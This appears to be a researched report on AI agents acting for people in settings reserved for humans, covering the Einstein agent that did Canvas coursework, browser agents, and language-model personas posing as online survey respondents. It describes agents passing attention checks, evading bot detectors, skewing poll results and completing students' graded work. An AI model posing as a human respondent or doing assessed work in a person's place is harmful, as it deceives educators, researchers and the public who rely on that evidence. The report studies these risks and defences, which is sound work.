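# When AI agents may act for people in settings reserved for humans

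## What it means to keep a setting for humans

In October 2026 OpenAI let its chatbot ChatGPT operate the tabs a user has open in the Chrome browser. One of the company's sample requests was to fill out an on-screen form before a visit to a new dentist and add the appointment to two calendars. Rijo (2026), in *ChatGPT gains control of Chrome tabs to fill forms and send messages*, lists it with requests to compare three couches and to draft an email to a contractor. The dentist's form differs from these other tasks because the practice assumes that the patient has read the questions. Such forms usually cover allergies, medicines and past operations, and they often end with a line where the patient declares the answers true and consents to treatment.

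Organisers of exams, opinion polls, elections, peer review, jury trials and much else in public and commercial life expect the participants to be human. AI systems can now log in and take part in many of these activities on someone's behalf. Whether they may do so depends on who reserved the activity for humans, in what words, and for what purpose.

### Agents, principals and delegation

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out tasks by taking actions, such as clicking, typing, buying or submitting, rather than only producing text. A browser agent uses a web browser to act on ordinary websites, often in accounts its user has already logged into. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, a 2025 essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, says that an agent's user can be another agent, as when a general chatbot passes a medical question to a specialised one. The human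 who made the original request may then be several steps removed from the final action.

The principal is the person on whose behalf an agent acts. A principal delegates a task by giving someone or something else the task and the authority to carry it out. Both terms come from the law of agency, which governs brokers, employees and others who act for someone else. Under that law, the relationship begins when the principal shows that the agent is to act for them and the agent agrees. The principal keeps the right to control the agent.

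*Agents Aren't Agents*, an anonymous manuscript submitted to the machine-learning conference ICLR 2026, argues that an AI agent cannot fill the legal role of an agent. Software cannot enter an agreement, hold property or lose a licence. Several parties also steer it at once: the company that trained the model, the one that hosts it, the developer who built a product around it and the user who typed the request. So "agent" is a technical term here, not a legal one, and calling the dentist's patient a principal does not settle who is liable if the form is wrong.

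The extent of the delegation does carry over from the human case. Users of AI agents delegate, in the manuscript's words, "outcomes, not just clicks". Someone who asks an agent to move the afternoon's meetings around a 3 pm appointment leaves it to check calendars, write to the other attendees and propose new times. Those attendees may get messages that the principal never saw.

A reserved setting is an activity in which a law, contract, institutional rule or custom requires or assumes that a human takes part in person.

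### Four ways of reserving a setting

Statutes cover the most formal cases. The US federal law on jury service requires jurors, among other conditions, to be citizens, to be at least 18 and to have lived in the district for a year. The whole list presupposes a human juror, so the drafters didn't need to state that requirement.

A website's terms of service are a contract that binds only the people who accept it, which normally includes anyone who opens an account. Pattison, Boulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure*, name Amazon, WhatsApp and the New York Times among the companies whose terms restrict automated access. Terms also commonly forbid users to share their login details. A site can back the contract with technical blocks. In the United States, it can also invoke the federal anti-hacking statute against someone who gets round them, as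 Amazon did when it sued Perplexity over a shopping agent.

Institutions make rules for the people who belong to them or want something from them, such as a university's exam regulations or a journal's instructions to its referees. They set their own penalties, such as a failed module or the loss of a reviewing role, and can rewrite the rules from one year to the next. Legislatures have been slower. Pattison and colleagues found only two mentions of agentic AI at the federal level in the United States, in a defence act of December 2025 and an appropriations report of May 2026, and knew of nothing at the state level.

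Custom can keep a setting for humans without any written rule. Members of a bereavement group expect to be talking to other bereaved people, and a guest who sends an agent to give a wedding toast breaks a custom, even if no written rule forbids it. Pattison and colleagues want websites to be far more open to agents, but they accept that support groups and other "forums for humans" may have grounds to keep agents out, as an exception that needs concrete justification.

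Many older rules never use the word "human", because their drafters knew of no alternative. For example, an exam regulation might forbid a candidate to let "another person" sit the paper. In 1990 that wording covered every possible substitute. Read literally, it does not cover an AI agent, which is not a person, so a candidate who uses one has not broken it. But if the regulation is read for its purpose, which was always that candidates do the work themselves, using an agent breaks it as clearly as hiring a friend would. Even the word "person" does not always single out humans, since in law it often covers companies.

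The silence leaves other questions open besides permission. If an agent types the patient's name on the signature line, has the patient signed? Must the patient tell the practice that an agent filled in the form? Who is responsible if the agent leaves out an allergy? A rule written before anyone could ask these questions seldom answers them, and two reasonable readers can reach opposite conclusions.

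Contracts often have the reverse problem, in that a ban on "bots" may cover more than its drafters had reason to consider. Pattison and colleagues complain that website terms and statutes aimed at scrapers (programs that copy pages in bulk) now also apply to an agent running one errand for one paying customer.

### Why anyone reserves a setting

A driving examiner watches a candidate park to learn how well the candidate drives. If a machine steers, the car still ends up at the kerb, but the examiner learns nothing about the candidate. Coursework is likewise evidence about a student only if the student does it, so it stops being evidence when an agent such as Einstein does the student's work inside the Canvas course platform.

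Elections are also meant to give each person an equal say. An agent that submitted one voter's choice would preserve that equality, but one person running a hundred agents under a hundred names would break it, even if every agent followed its instructions faithfully. The organiser therefore has to make sure that each person has only one ballot counted.

Sometimes a person has a duty to give others their own judgement. An editor who sends a manuscript to a particular chemist wants that chemist's opinion of it and is not testing the chemist. The chemist has agreed to give that opinion, and an agent's report could catch every error in the manuscript without being what the chemist promised.

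A fourth reason is consent and commitment. A patient who agrees to an operation takes on its risks, and the surgeon needs to know that the patient accepted them. Delegation has a long history even here. Pattison and colleagues point out that medicine lets a surrogate decide for a patient who cannot, and that the surrogate carries the patient's authority. But that arrangement exists for people who are unable to decide, so it offers little guidance on a patient who is able to decide but would rather not read the form.

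The last reason is that the owner of the setting may want to protect revenue or control. A free recipe site depends on advertising, and an agent that fetches the list of ingredients buys nothing from the advertisers. In *Turns out Dead Internet Theory was right*, Osmonbekov (2026) explains that online business in general developed around human visitors, with advertisers paying for impressions and site owners counting page views and tracking how many visitors go on to buy. Agents can also add costs. Platforms told Pattison and colleagues that an agent answering one query may produce 20 times the traffic of a human user. Pattison and colleagues still doubt that lost advertising justifies blocking agents, since the law already lets people use ad blockers.

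These purposes often overlap. A paid survey needs real people's opinions, and it needs each person to respond only once. A shop may say it bans agents to prevent fraud, and the ban may do so while also keeping customers from using a rival's shopping assistant. Because the stated reason for a rule may not be the main one, it is worth asking what would go wrong if an agent did the act.

### One form filled in three ways

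A patient can leave more or less of the dentist's form to software. If the patient types the answers and the browser's autofill supplies the name and address, the software is a tool, and everything the dentist will rely on comes from the patient.

Now suppose an agent goes through the patient's old records, proposes answers for the form, marks the question about blood thinners as unresolved, and leaves the form unsent. The patient corrects two entries, reads the consent paragraph and signs. The agent has assisted with an act that the patient still does.

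In the last version, the patient makes the request and goes to work. The agent fills in every box, ticks the one confirming that the patient has read the privacy notice, and submits the form. This is substitution, because the agent has done the act in the patient's place. OpenAI's samples allow both. In one, the user asks ChatGPT to complete an event registration form "and stop before submitting", but the dentist request has no such limit.

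The final click is a poor test of how much a person contributed. A patient who submits twenty answers written by an agent without reading them has contributed very little. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* offers a finer scale based on the user's role. From least to most agent autonomy, the user is an operator, a collaborator, a consultant, an approver or an observer. Autonomy here means the extent to which developers design an agent to work without its user's involvement. This design choice is separate from capability, since a developer can require a very capable agent to consult its user before every step.

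The essay describes the same research request at rising levels of the scale. When the user is an operator, the user plans the work, and the agent suggests search terms and summarises reports when asked. A collaborator divides the plan with the agent, perhaps handing over the reading and keeping the data analysis. When the user is only a consultant, the agent plans and carries out the work. The user can pause it and ask for changes but may be unable to take over.

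This scale measures how much the user is involved, but a reserved setting may depend on the person doing one particular part of the act. A student who edits each paragraph of an essay that an agent drafts is heavily involved, but may still have handed over the work the examiner wants to assess. A diner who lets an agent book a table unobserved has probably given up nothing the restaurant cares about. Whether an agent assists or substitutes therefore depends on the reason for the rule. On the dentist's form, the medical history needs to come from someone who knows it, while the consent line needs the patient to have understood and agreed.

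### What browser agents can do at the end of 2026

AI agents that can operate a computer have been available as products for about two years. Furze (2026), in *Computer Using AI is Solved*, dates their start to October 2024, when Anthropic released an experimental version of Claude that could operate a computer, though only inside a virtual machine with a handful of programs. OpenAI followed in January 2025 with a preview called Operator. Some products have since been retired, including Atlas, a browser OpenAI built around its agent, but the function has spread into the browsers people already use. Anthropic offers Claude in Chrome on all its paid plans. Google announced its own Chrome agent, auto browse, in January 2026, and its testers had already used it to schedule appointments and fill out tedious forms, according to Bloomberg Law's *Google Chrome’s AI Agent Can Now Browse Web on Behalf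 of Users* (2026).

Furze, who writes about AI in education, thinks AI computer use is mostly solved. Test results are more mixed, partly because the tests measure different things. OpenAI's launch announcement for *GPT-6 Astra* lists online forms, customer records and calendars among the jobs the model can take over. It also reports that the model scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a set of computer tasks, with credit for partly finished work.

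In *EverydayBench*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave 23 agent set-ups 77 everyday requests, such as recommending rental studios within a budget. The two best set-ups each passed 42 (54.55%), and the pass rate across all runs was 32.30%. Even strong agents often lost points for claims that the web pages they cited did not fully support. The benchmark grades finished research and documents, so it is weak evidence of how well agents act inside a user's account. More direct evidence comes from *FP-Agent* (Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria, 2026), in which seven browser agents had to book a flight, shop and post in a forum on a purpose-built test site. All seven completed every task, typically within three minutes.

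It has become easier for an agent to submit a form than to get its contents right. This is awkward for a setting reserved for humans, because the recipient may get a complete and plausible form whether or not the contents are correct.

Developers build stopping points into their agents. According to Google's help page *Ask Gemini in Chrome to complete tasks for you with auto browse*, the agent may ask the user to take over to make a final payment, accept terms of service or create an account. It also aims to get confirmation before it submits a web form or sends a message. These are all checks with the user, whom Google holds responsible for whatever the agent does, including unexpected purchases. None of them alerts the website that an agent is at work.

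A website often has no simple way to tell whether a customer or an AI agent is using the customer's account. After a login, a site typically gives the browser a small token called a cookie, which the browser sends back with each later request so that the user doesn't have to enter the password on every page. OpenAI tells users that ChatGPT can work in their regular Chrome browser, "including sites where you’re already signed in". An agent working that way sends the same cookie from the same computer, usually over the same home internet connection, so its requests look like the customer's own.

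ChatGPT also has a cloud browser, which leaves different traces because it runs on a remote computer with its own cookies and logins. Notebookcheck reports that it keeps working after the user's own machine is off. *Hands-On with ChatGPT Work’s New Cloud Browser Feature* (Voorhees, 2026) describes an August 2026 addition that lets the browser log in to sites without revealing the password to the model.

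Agents can be detected, though. In the experiment by Wang and colleagues, the bot detection of Cloudflare, a company that protects many websites, caught only one of the seven agents. The researchers' own classifier caught all seven and could tell them apart, mainly from how they typed, scrolled and moved the mouse. Some agents pasted whole answers at once, and some jumped straight to a button without moving the pointer in between. The researchers trained the classifier on about 1,000 runs per agent and 546 runs by human volunteers, all students at one university. Developers could train later agents to move more like people, and a site using the method would also have to record the same details about its human visitors.

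Traffic statistics have the same gap. The security firm HUMAN reported that traffic from agents that click links and fill out forms grew 7,851% in a year, a figure that Osmonbekov quotes without the starting level. HUMAN sells bot detection, and detection tools count only the automated traffic that identifies itself or matches a known pattern. An undeclared agent working in a customer's session may be recorded as the customer.

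## Online courses and exams: the Einstein agent and Canvas

Universities run much of their teaching through learning management systems, websites where students watch lectures, join discussions, take quizzes and hand in essays. The American company Instructure makes Canvas, one of the most popular of these systems. In the last week of February 2026, a start-up called Companion began advertising Einstein, an agent that would log in to Canvas as the student and do the coursework.

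### Einstein's claims and the evidence for them

Companion's website described Einstein as "an AI with a computer" that would watch lectures, write papers, post in discussions and submit homework every day. Its founder, Advait Paliwal, was 22 and had dropped out of a master's degree at Brown University. According to an Inside Higher Ed report reposted in the UCLA Faculty Association's *Straws in the Wind* (2026), Einstein could help with any subject, kept working while the student slept, and needed only the student's Canvas login.

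At launch, nobody outside the company had verified its claims about Einstein. Particle's *Companion’s ‘Einstein’ Claims It Can Log In to Canvas*, a digest of the early coverage, notes that reporters wondered whether hidden human workers were involved. Michelle Kassorla tried the product on her son's computer and found within minutes that it was a wrapper, a thin layer of software over somebody else's agent. Downes (2026) quotes her alarm. The underlying agent was OpenClaw, an open-source program that runs on the user's machine, and she had potentially given it access to everything on the computer. Watkins, in *Einstein & The Rise of Nuisance Tech*, could not tell whether Einstein was a hoax, a failed launch or a piece of theatre.

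The best evidence that Einstein worked comes from The Atlantic's *Is Schoolwork Optional Now?* (2026). A reporter enrolled in a free online introductory statistics course, hardly read the course website, and had Einstein do the coursework. The agent completed all eight modules and seven quizzes in less than an hour and earned a perfect score, though it took one quiz 15 times.

That was a single run on a self-paced course with very forgiving quizzes. Second Breakfast's *Secret Agent Man* had argued at the launch that agents could not complete real courses consistently, because every professor teaches, grades and sets up Canvas pages differently. One statistics course doesn't answer that objection, but later evidence has weakened it considerably. In August 2026, an MIT committee concluded that AI could complete almost all the written assignments the institute gives its undergraduates (Spitalniak,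 2026, *AI can complete ‘almost’ all written assignments for MIT undergrads, report says*). A month later, Kästner (2026) wrote in *How I changed teaching after AI managed to do all my homework* that agents could do every assignment in an upper-level course on building machine-learning products.

### How Einstein disappeared

Einstein's website changed within hours of the first complaints. The Cheat Sheet's *(424) LMS Killer Einstein Rebrands, In Hours, Then Dies* compares saved copies from the same Tuesday. In the morning the site advertised that Einstein read, solved and submitted assignments, but by the afternoon it was advertising a "personal tutor" that guided students through the thinking. The newsletter's writer doubts that the software itself had changed. By Thursday 26 February the page was gone. Educators Technology's *Agentic AI in Education Guide* (2026) reports more than 124,000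 visitors in the first 48 hours.

Reports differ on who forced the withdrawal. Paliwal told Inside Higher Ed that Instructure, Canvas's parent company, had sent a cease-and-desist letter. In Times Higher Education's *Strange case of ‘Einstein AI’ spotlights chatbot concerns* (2026), he instead mentions a letter from CMG Worldwide, which licenses Albert Einstein's name for the Hebrew University of Jerusalem. In a statement, CMG accused Companion of violating trademark and publicity rights. The Atlantic later reported several letters, including one from Instructure, and Educators Technology names both senders, so both companies probably sent letters. CMG's complaint was about the name, so it gave no protection against an agent with the same functions and a different name.

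Paliwal said the aim was to warn educators. Watkins doubts this because someone committed to a provocation would be unlikely to have rewritten the page as an advertisement for tutoring.

### Browsers that could already do the same

Students could use other agents to complete work in Canvas before Einstein appeared. Months earlier, Mills had tested Comet, a browser with a built-in agent that the AI company Perplexity was giving to students for free. Mills's *The time to reckon with AI agents in digital learning spaces* reports that Comet "jumped right into completing quizzes" in a Canvas account that held no student data. ChatGPT's agent offered the same function to subscribers for $20 a month. Another instructor, Tim Mousel, had posted a video of an agent completing a Canvas course. Viewers sent it to the largest platform companies, which replied that they would work on solutions.

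OpenAI's browser Atlas added to the concern in October 2025. Stacker's *Cheating beyond ChatGPT* points out that such browsers can operate both Canvas and testing software. Watkins thought these browsers were a more likely threat than Einstein, because most students want something convenient and few will run their own agent.

Before agents, students could paste an assignment into a chatbot and paste the answer back, but they had to find the assignment and copy the text themselves. With an agent, as Anna Mills puts it in MLA's *Educational Technologies and AI Agents* (2026), the student doesn't even need to know what the assignment was about.

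### Requests to block agents

Yun Moh's team had tried to detect agents in Canvas by looking for signs such as a burst of quizzes submitted very quickly, but agents can change their pace. Moh asked Instructure to stop agents from logging in on behalf of students, and the company marked the request "Will not consider", Mills reports. Instructure told reporters that it "will never be able to completely disallow AI agents" and could not control tools running on a student's own device, according to The Verge's *Ai agents cheating school students*.

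Anthology, which makes the rival platform Blackboard, published a first response, Gore and Burrett's *The Latest Front in the Battle for Academic Integrity*, in October 2025. Blackboard's *Responding to the Threat of AI Agents in Pedagogy* (2026) says that agents that replace learning are unethical, but concedes that no platform can reliably detect an agent working in a student's account, "much less block one". The company asked agent makers to sign their agents' requests cryptographically so that platforms could recognise the agents.

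The classifier that caught all seven browser agents on the test site suggests that detection is less hopeless than this. But a university would need much stronger proof than a website does, because a student wrongly accused of cheating can lose a degree, while a shop that wrongly blocks a customer loses a sale. A classifier trained on other people could also mistake some disabled students for software because they type or move a pointer in unusual ways.

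Teachers wanted the AI companies to act. In October 2025 the Modern Language Association (MLA), the main American body for teachers of language and literature, asked in a statement that institutions have "the ability and option to block agentic AI when needed". Downes also quotes the statement's warning of a closed loop, in which AI writes the assignment, an agent submits the answer and an AI system grades it. Mills, who helped to draft the statement, had already suggested that companies could tell their agents not to complete work while logged in to a student's account.

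The New York Times tested ChatGPT, Gemini and Grammarly in August 2026, and none of them declined to write a student's paper. The companies did not stop their agents from entering course platforms. When educators asked them to make the agents identify themselves there, most of the replies amounted to a refusal. Perplexity said identification "would put the student's privacy and security at risk". *Six Words and a Login*, by the blogger rawveg, and *智能体成“逃课神器”？* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, relay the findings.

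Perplexity's argument is somewhat persuasive for a disabled student who uses an agent to operate the site, because a label could reveal the disability. It is odd as a general defence, because a university login often gives access to a student's email and financial-aid records too. One academic told Times Higher Education that giving the login to an unknown third party was "extremely dangerous". The University of Iowa warns that an agent inside a course can also reach classmates' discussion posts and the list of students.

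Public pressure may have worked once. Google suspended a "homework help" button in Chrome in 2025, and Mills thinks a Washington Post column may have been the reason.

### What a grade and an exercise are for

A grade is meant to show what a student can do. When a nursing school passes someone in drug calculations, a hospital assumes that this nurse can work out a dose. The hospital would learn more from a score of 60% that the student earned unaided than from a 100% earned by an agent. A student who admits that an agent took the quiz has been honest, but the school still doesn't know whether the student can do the arithmetic.

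Students benefit from a practice exercise by doing it, as with piano scales, whether or not it proves anything to anyone. A student who delegates it gets a finished exercise but no practice. Slashdot's *AI Boosted Homework Scores, Then Exam Scores Dropped* (2026) relays a report from The Economist, whose headline finding is what one would expect if students were delegating their practice. Students' study time and paid work are also changing. *Is mass cheating the inevitable result of AI's rise?* (Rowsell, 2026) cites a British survey in which independent study fell from 13.6 to 11.6 hours a week in a year. The share of students with paid jobs in term time had risen to 68%, and the survey's publishers thought the jobs might explain the fall in study time.

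An adult learning Spanish for pleasure can have an agent do the exercises without wronging anyone. Canvas quizzes are harder to judge because they are often both practice and part of the grade. Grading them encourages students to practise but also gives them a reason to have an agent do the work.

A student who answers a classmate's discussion post spends time on someone they believe has read the same book. In an interview relayed by IT之家, Karen Costa, who has taught online for 20 years, recalled wondering whether the other person was just a bot.

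### The exam scribe

Exam boards have long allowed one person to do part of another's exam. A candidate who cannot write by hand, perhaps because of a broken wrist, may dictate the answers to a scribe. Under the Joint Council for Qualifications' common rules for school exams in the United Kingdom, a scribe must write down the answers as the candidate dictates them. The scribe may not give factual help or advise the candidate which question to choose or when to move on.

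Suppose a candidate in a history exam dictates a four-page answer on why the German currency collapsed in 1923, and a scribe writes it down. If the candidate says 1932 by mistake, the scribe has to write 1932, because correcting the date would supply part of the answer. The amount of help is irrelevant, because the exam tests knowledge of history and the candidate has supplied all of it.

The same help could be substitution in another exam, such as a handwriting test, where the scribe would be performing the skill being tested. Spelling is an intermediate case, and a candidate who wants credit for it has to dictate the words letter by letter.

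An AI agent can work as a scribe. A student who cannot use a mouse might tell a browser agent to open question four, type in a dictated paragraph and press "next". A human scribe may do all of this. But the same agent would also write the paragraph itself if asked, and the examiner would see no difference in the result. Exam centres reduce this risk with human scribes by selecting and training them, and by not letting friends or relatives do the job. The equivalent for software would be a tool that can transcribe and navigate but cannot compose, running on a machine that the exam centre controls. A ban on all automation would be easier to write, but it would exclude students who only want to dictate.

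### Changes since Einstein

Some universities apply their existing rules to agents. Durham University's *Agentic browsers and Companions* warns students that using such tools in an assessment would count as a deliberate attempt at deception. This treats the agent like a hired essay writer. Lawyers, Guns & Money's *why go to class when you can just horse around* (2026) quotes a similar suggestion that using either should bring the same penalty. The University of Iowa also relies on its computing policy, which students break when they hand over their login. This policy covers Einstein, but it less clearly covers an agent in the student's own browser, where the student has already signed in and shares no password.

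Confidence in detection software has meanwhile fallen. AFP's *Grappling with 'homework scams,' US universities shun AI detectors* (2026) describes the trend in the United States. Luckhurst's *More U.K. Universities End Turnitin Contracts as Concerns Mount* (2026) reports that Newcastle and Westminster have joined Southampton in deciding not to renew their contracts with the plagiarism checker Turnitin. Even a perfect text detector could not show who completed a multiple-choice quiz.

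Supervision has become more common instead. Princeton ended more than a century of unsupervised exams after an AI cheating scandal, according to IT之家. The University of Chicago's law school has banned phones, tablets and laptops from first-year classes. The Association of Chartered Certified Accountants decided to offer remote exams only in exceptional circumstances from March 2026. A law professor at Swansea University told Rowsell about going back to handwritten, in-person exams, but worried that smart glasses with cameras and speakers would let students cheat in those too.

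Other teachers have changed what they ask students to do. Kästner no longer tests understanding through anything students do at home, and relies on exams, a video demonstration and conversations with teaching assistants. The course's learning goals barely changed. Rowsell reports that a professor at Merrimack College in Massachusetts now has students write 200 to 400 words after each seminar about what they understood from it.

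### Whether the assessment is to blame

In 404 Media's *What's the Point of School When AI Can Do Your Homework?*, Paliwal defends Einstein by criticising the work it does for students. The founder compares students to horses, which became freer once cars replaced carriages, and questions whether memorising things to perform a task is education. Matthew Kirschenbaum, an English professor on the MLA's task force, has no sympathy for the product but agrees with part of the criticism. Kirschenbaum argues that universities have let students treat a degree as a purchase, and that software can now complete the purchase for them.

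The criticism is fair for a quiz that only checks whether students opened the reading, but it doesn't explain why agents can also do good assignments. Mills teaches an online writing course with drafts, free choice of topic, links to personal experience and shared annotation of texts, which is roughly what reformers recommend. Mills still expects that an agent could complete much of it. The MIT committee's finding covered almost all written work, and it is hard to believe that all of it was busywork. Better assignments can persuade students to do the work themselves, but a student who tells an agent to do everything due today may never read them.

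Unsupervised work has also become weak evidence of learning, however well the teacher designs it. Moving the test into a supervised room fixes that, but Kästner admits that some of the changes go against what research says about good teaching.

### Who bears the cost of supervision

CVC's *Safeguarding Academic Integrity in the Age of Agentic AI* (2025), written for California's community colleges, warns that a return to handwritten or in-person exams would be hardest on working adults, disabled students and people who rely on fully online courses. Mills notes that 57% of the courses these colleges offered in 2023 were fully online, and rawveg cites an analysis of federal data showing that 26.5% of US students took all their courses at a distance in autumn 2024. For a parent with a job, one exam on campus can mean a long drive and a lost day's pay, and some disabled students moved online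 because studying on campus never suited them.

Doing nothing would also hurt students who cannot come to a classroom. Mills told 404 Media that their degrees would lose their value if employers came to assume that an agent may have earned any online degree. The objection is therefore strong against moving all coursework into exam halls, but much weaker against holding one or two supervised assessments per course at a local centre, with evening sittings and scribes for those who need them. The weekly exercises could stay online and stop counting towards the grade, though some students would then skip them, as some always have.

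Oral exams by video would spare students the journey, although Mills points out that software can now generate audio and video too. Oral exams also take a lot of staff time. Kästner usually has between 100 and 170 students, and examining 170 of them for ten minutes each would take more than 28 hours.

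## Surveys: AI agents posing as respondents

Universities that stop trusting unsupervised work can supervise students in person, but survey researchers have moved away from in-person supervision. For about two decades, many have recruited participants through online platforms and paid them a dollar or two to answer questions at home, unsupervised. Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, made the practice popular. Many academics later switched to Prolific, a company that recruits participants specifically for research.

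*The Code of Professional Ethics and Practices* (2026), from the American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR), defines respondents as human beings. Under the code, the words "poll" and "survey" imply that the data come mainly from people. A parent may answer for a small child, but AI-generated responses do not count as coming from participants.

A worker on a survey platform may have an agent answer through the worker's own account, which is ordinary delegation. Someone else may invent a hundred people and have agents answer for all of them, in which case the agents have no principal whose opinions they could report. The researcher may be unable to tell the two cases apart, because both produce completed questionnaires with plausible answers.

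### An artificial respondent that passes the checks

Survey researchers have long used attention checks to catch people who click at random. These are questions that anyone who reads them will get right, such as an instruction to choose "disagree" in the third row. In November 2025, a political scientist at Dartmouth College showed that the checks no longer detect software posing as a respondent.

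In *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, Westwood (2025) built an artificial respondent on OpenAI's o4-mini model. For each run, a program drew a persona with an age, race, education, income, state and party, in proportions based on US census estimates. The model then answered as that person and kept a record of its earlier answers. Westwood gave each of 300 personas 20 attention checks, and the model made 10 errors in 6,000 trials, a pass rate of 99.8%. These trials were part of a larger set of 43,800 evaluated answers.

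The answers were also internally consistent. Richer personas reported higher rents, and an 88-year-old with three children reported spending no time at children's sports events. When Westwood told the model to favour the Republicans, their candidate's share on a question about the 2028 presidential election rose from 38.3% to 97.3%. When the instruction favoured the Democrats, the Republican's share fell to 1%.

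To save time, Westwood had the model produce most of these answers directly, without a survey website, and demonstrated the full process separately. The 99.8% is therefore evidence about the quality of the answers, and much weaker evidence that an agent could keep an account on a survey platform for months. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reply to Westwood* that an agent that completes a survey from a link has done less than one that has to build a credible account history while the platform checks its identity and devices. They also object that Westwood withheld code, although Westwood withheld only the scripts that enter answers into a live survey, to prevent misuse. One of the letter's five signatories works for Prolific and another used to advise it.

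### How few responses reverse a close poll

Suppose that in a poll of 1,500 people, 735 support one candidate, 720 support the other and 45 are undecided. The lead is one percentage point, or 15 responses. If someone adds 16 responses for the trailing candidate, about 1% of the sample, that candidate leads 736 to 735.

A lead of one response is well within the margin of error, which is about 2.5 points on each candidate's share in a poll of this size. Putting the trailing candidate 2.5 points ahead takes 54 added responses, because the first 15 close the gap and the other 39 make up a 2.5-point lead among 1,554 responses. The margin of error on a lead is nearly twice as wide as on a single share, so a stricter test would require a little over 90 added responses.

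Westwood got similar numbers from seven national polls that averaged 1,599 respondents and were taken in the last week of the 2024 presidential campaign. Adding between 10 and 52 responses would have changed which candidate led, and adding between 55 and 97 would have put the new leader ahead by more than the margin of error. Averaging several polls gives only limited protection. In a simulation with ten polls, adding fewer than 30 biased responses to each of five of them made a narrow lead look like a tie.

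These are calculations, and nobody tampered with the polls. To tamper with one, an attacker would need accounts on the right panel, and the pollster would have to select those accounts. Westwood thinks polls that recruit through random phone numbers or postal addresses are probably immune, and that surveys anyone can join are most at risk.

The added responses also have to favor the same candidate. If fifteen workers use agents to save time and the agents split eight to seven between the candidates, the lead changes by only one response.

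Experiments are more exposed, because agents can bias the results in the same direction without being instructed to. Westwood gave the model an experiment on whether people are more likely to support a US military strike when the target is not a democracy. In an earlier replication with human respondents, 50% supported a strike on a non-democracy and 41% a strike on a democracy, a gap of 9 points. The model's figures were 57% and 23%, a gap of 34 points. The model also guessed the hypothesis correctly in more than 84% of trials. Agents like this would make a real effect look much larger than it is, and researchers are less likely to question data that confirm what they expected.

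### How many respondents are agents

Gordon, Rothschild and colleagues (2026) tried to count the agents already taking part in surveys, and reported the results in *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers*. They recruited 5,200 respondents in 13 conditions on 10 platforms and ran an automated check for signs of an agent. The check flagged 11% to 16% of respondents on Mechanical Turk and 1% or fewer on every other platform. The flagged responses looked more like those of old scripted bots, which answer badly, than those of language models. Differences in the quality of human answers between types of platform were several times larger than any effect of agents.

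Prolific, which sells survey samples, funded this study and built the detection tool. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* reports that two of the authors, including Gordon, work for the company and that a third once advised it. The others said that Prolific had not paid them. The company has used the results in its marketing. *The AI agent debate in online research* (Bradley, 2026), an open letter from Prolific's chief executive, quotes the study's finding that a good response costs $8.26 on direct panels, the type of platform Prolific runs, and $74.43 on marketplaces.

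Westwood, who had declined an invitation to collaborate on the study, responded to its findings by pointing to Prolific's financial stake. Westwood also told Retraction Watch that nobody could verify the claims, because the company had not made the tool available to outside researchers. In Prolific's trial, the tool caught all 125 surveys completed by agents and cleared all 124 completed by humans. However, the agent surveys came from only five agents, one of them built by Prolific, so the trial cannot show how well the tool would catch an unfamiliar agent.

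An independent study of seven platforms, *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* (Zhang, Walatka and colleagues, 2026), answers part of this objection. Researchers at five universities first gave 12 detection tests to 211 people in person to measure how often real humans fail each one. Some tests had failure rates above 16%, too high to be useful for counting agents. The researchers kept the five tests that worked best and treated anyone who failed at least one as a possible agent. This flagged only 2.4% of the people tested in person, but every commercial agent running on simple instructions.

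On the platforms, the failure rate ranged from 6.0% on Prolific to 41.0% on Mechanical Turk, which stopped taking new customers at the end of July 2026. The rate on Qualtrics's panel was 19.6%. Both studies found Mechanical Turk by far the worst. On the other platforms, Zhang and colleagues' rates are much higher than Gordon and colleagues', partly because the five tests catch more than agents. For example, a person who pastes in a paragraph from a chatbot can fail the typing test. The samples were also small. Prolific's 6.0% is 12 people out of 200, which is not statistically different from the rate among people tested in person. Prolific's favourable result about its own platform has held up fairly well, but the claim of 1% or less for nearly all the other platforms is less certain.

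Neither study could count agents that passed every test. To see whether such an agent was practical, Zhang and colleagues had a designer with full knowledge of their tests build one. The tests never detected it, but it took 22.5 minutes to finish a survey that took humans 8.2, and it spent $6.23 to earn $1. Westwood had estimated that a simpler agent, which did not have to beat these tests, would spend about five cents on a typical survey that paid $1.50. CloudResearch, another seller of samples, estimates that real AI agents make up less than 0.1% of its own panel, but expects capable agents to become cheaper.

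Researchers can also easily suspect agents where there may be none. In *Online behavioral studies are vulnerable to agentic AI*, Van der Stigchel and colleagues suspected from response times that bots had entered one of their Prolific datasets. They now accept a critic's demonstration that the response-time patterns did not establish this, but they maintain that agents can do online behavioral experiments.

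A survey with an open link has few of the protections of a managed panel. *Safeguarding Data Integrity in Online Podiatry Research* describes one that went online in September 2025. The researchers expected about 60 responses and had 32 after three weeks. In the fourth week the number jumped to 2,334, and they suspected that AI had generated most of the responses.

### Workers who ask a chatbot for help

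Many respondents who use AI paste in answers from a chatbot rather than sending an agent. Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, looked for this in a five-minute survey about drones and privacy that they ran in the summer of 2025. They flagged participants who copied survey text and pasted in text from elsewhere, pasted something for every open question, or admitted using AI. They flagged 8% of participants on Prolific (4 of 50) and 83.7% on Mechanical Turk (41 of 49).

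Xu and Malkin could not confirm that any particular answer came from a chatbot, but the flagged participants behaved oddly. Only 67.4% of them passed a reading question that the main chatbots answer easily, compared with 90.9% of the others. Perhaps they used a chatbot for the written answers and clicked through the multiple-choice questions themselves without reading.

Better evidence comes from chat records. Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, matched 712,930 survey submissions to the ChatGPT histories of 408 Prolific workers who used ChatGPT at least weekly. About 68% of the workers had used ChatGPT on a study at least once, but it had contributed to only 1% of the submissions. Twenty-one workers accounted for 64% of those submissions. The true rate could be higher, because most of the workers also used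 other chatbots and the researchers did not have those records. The rate across Prolific as a whole could be lower, because many workers use ChatGPT less often.

The workers risked little by using AI, because researchers approved 99.6% of the AI-assisted submissions for payment, including all 60 submissions they had ruled on where the visible instructions prohibited AI.

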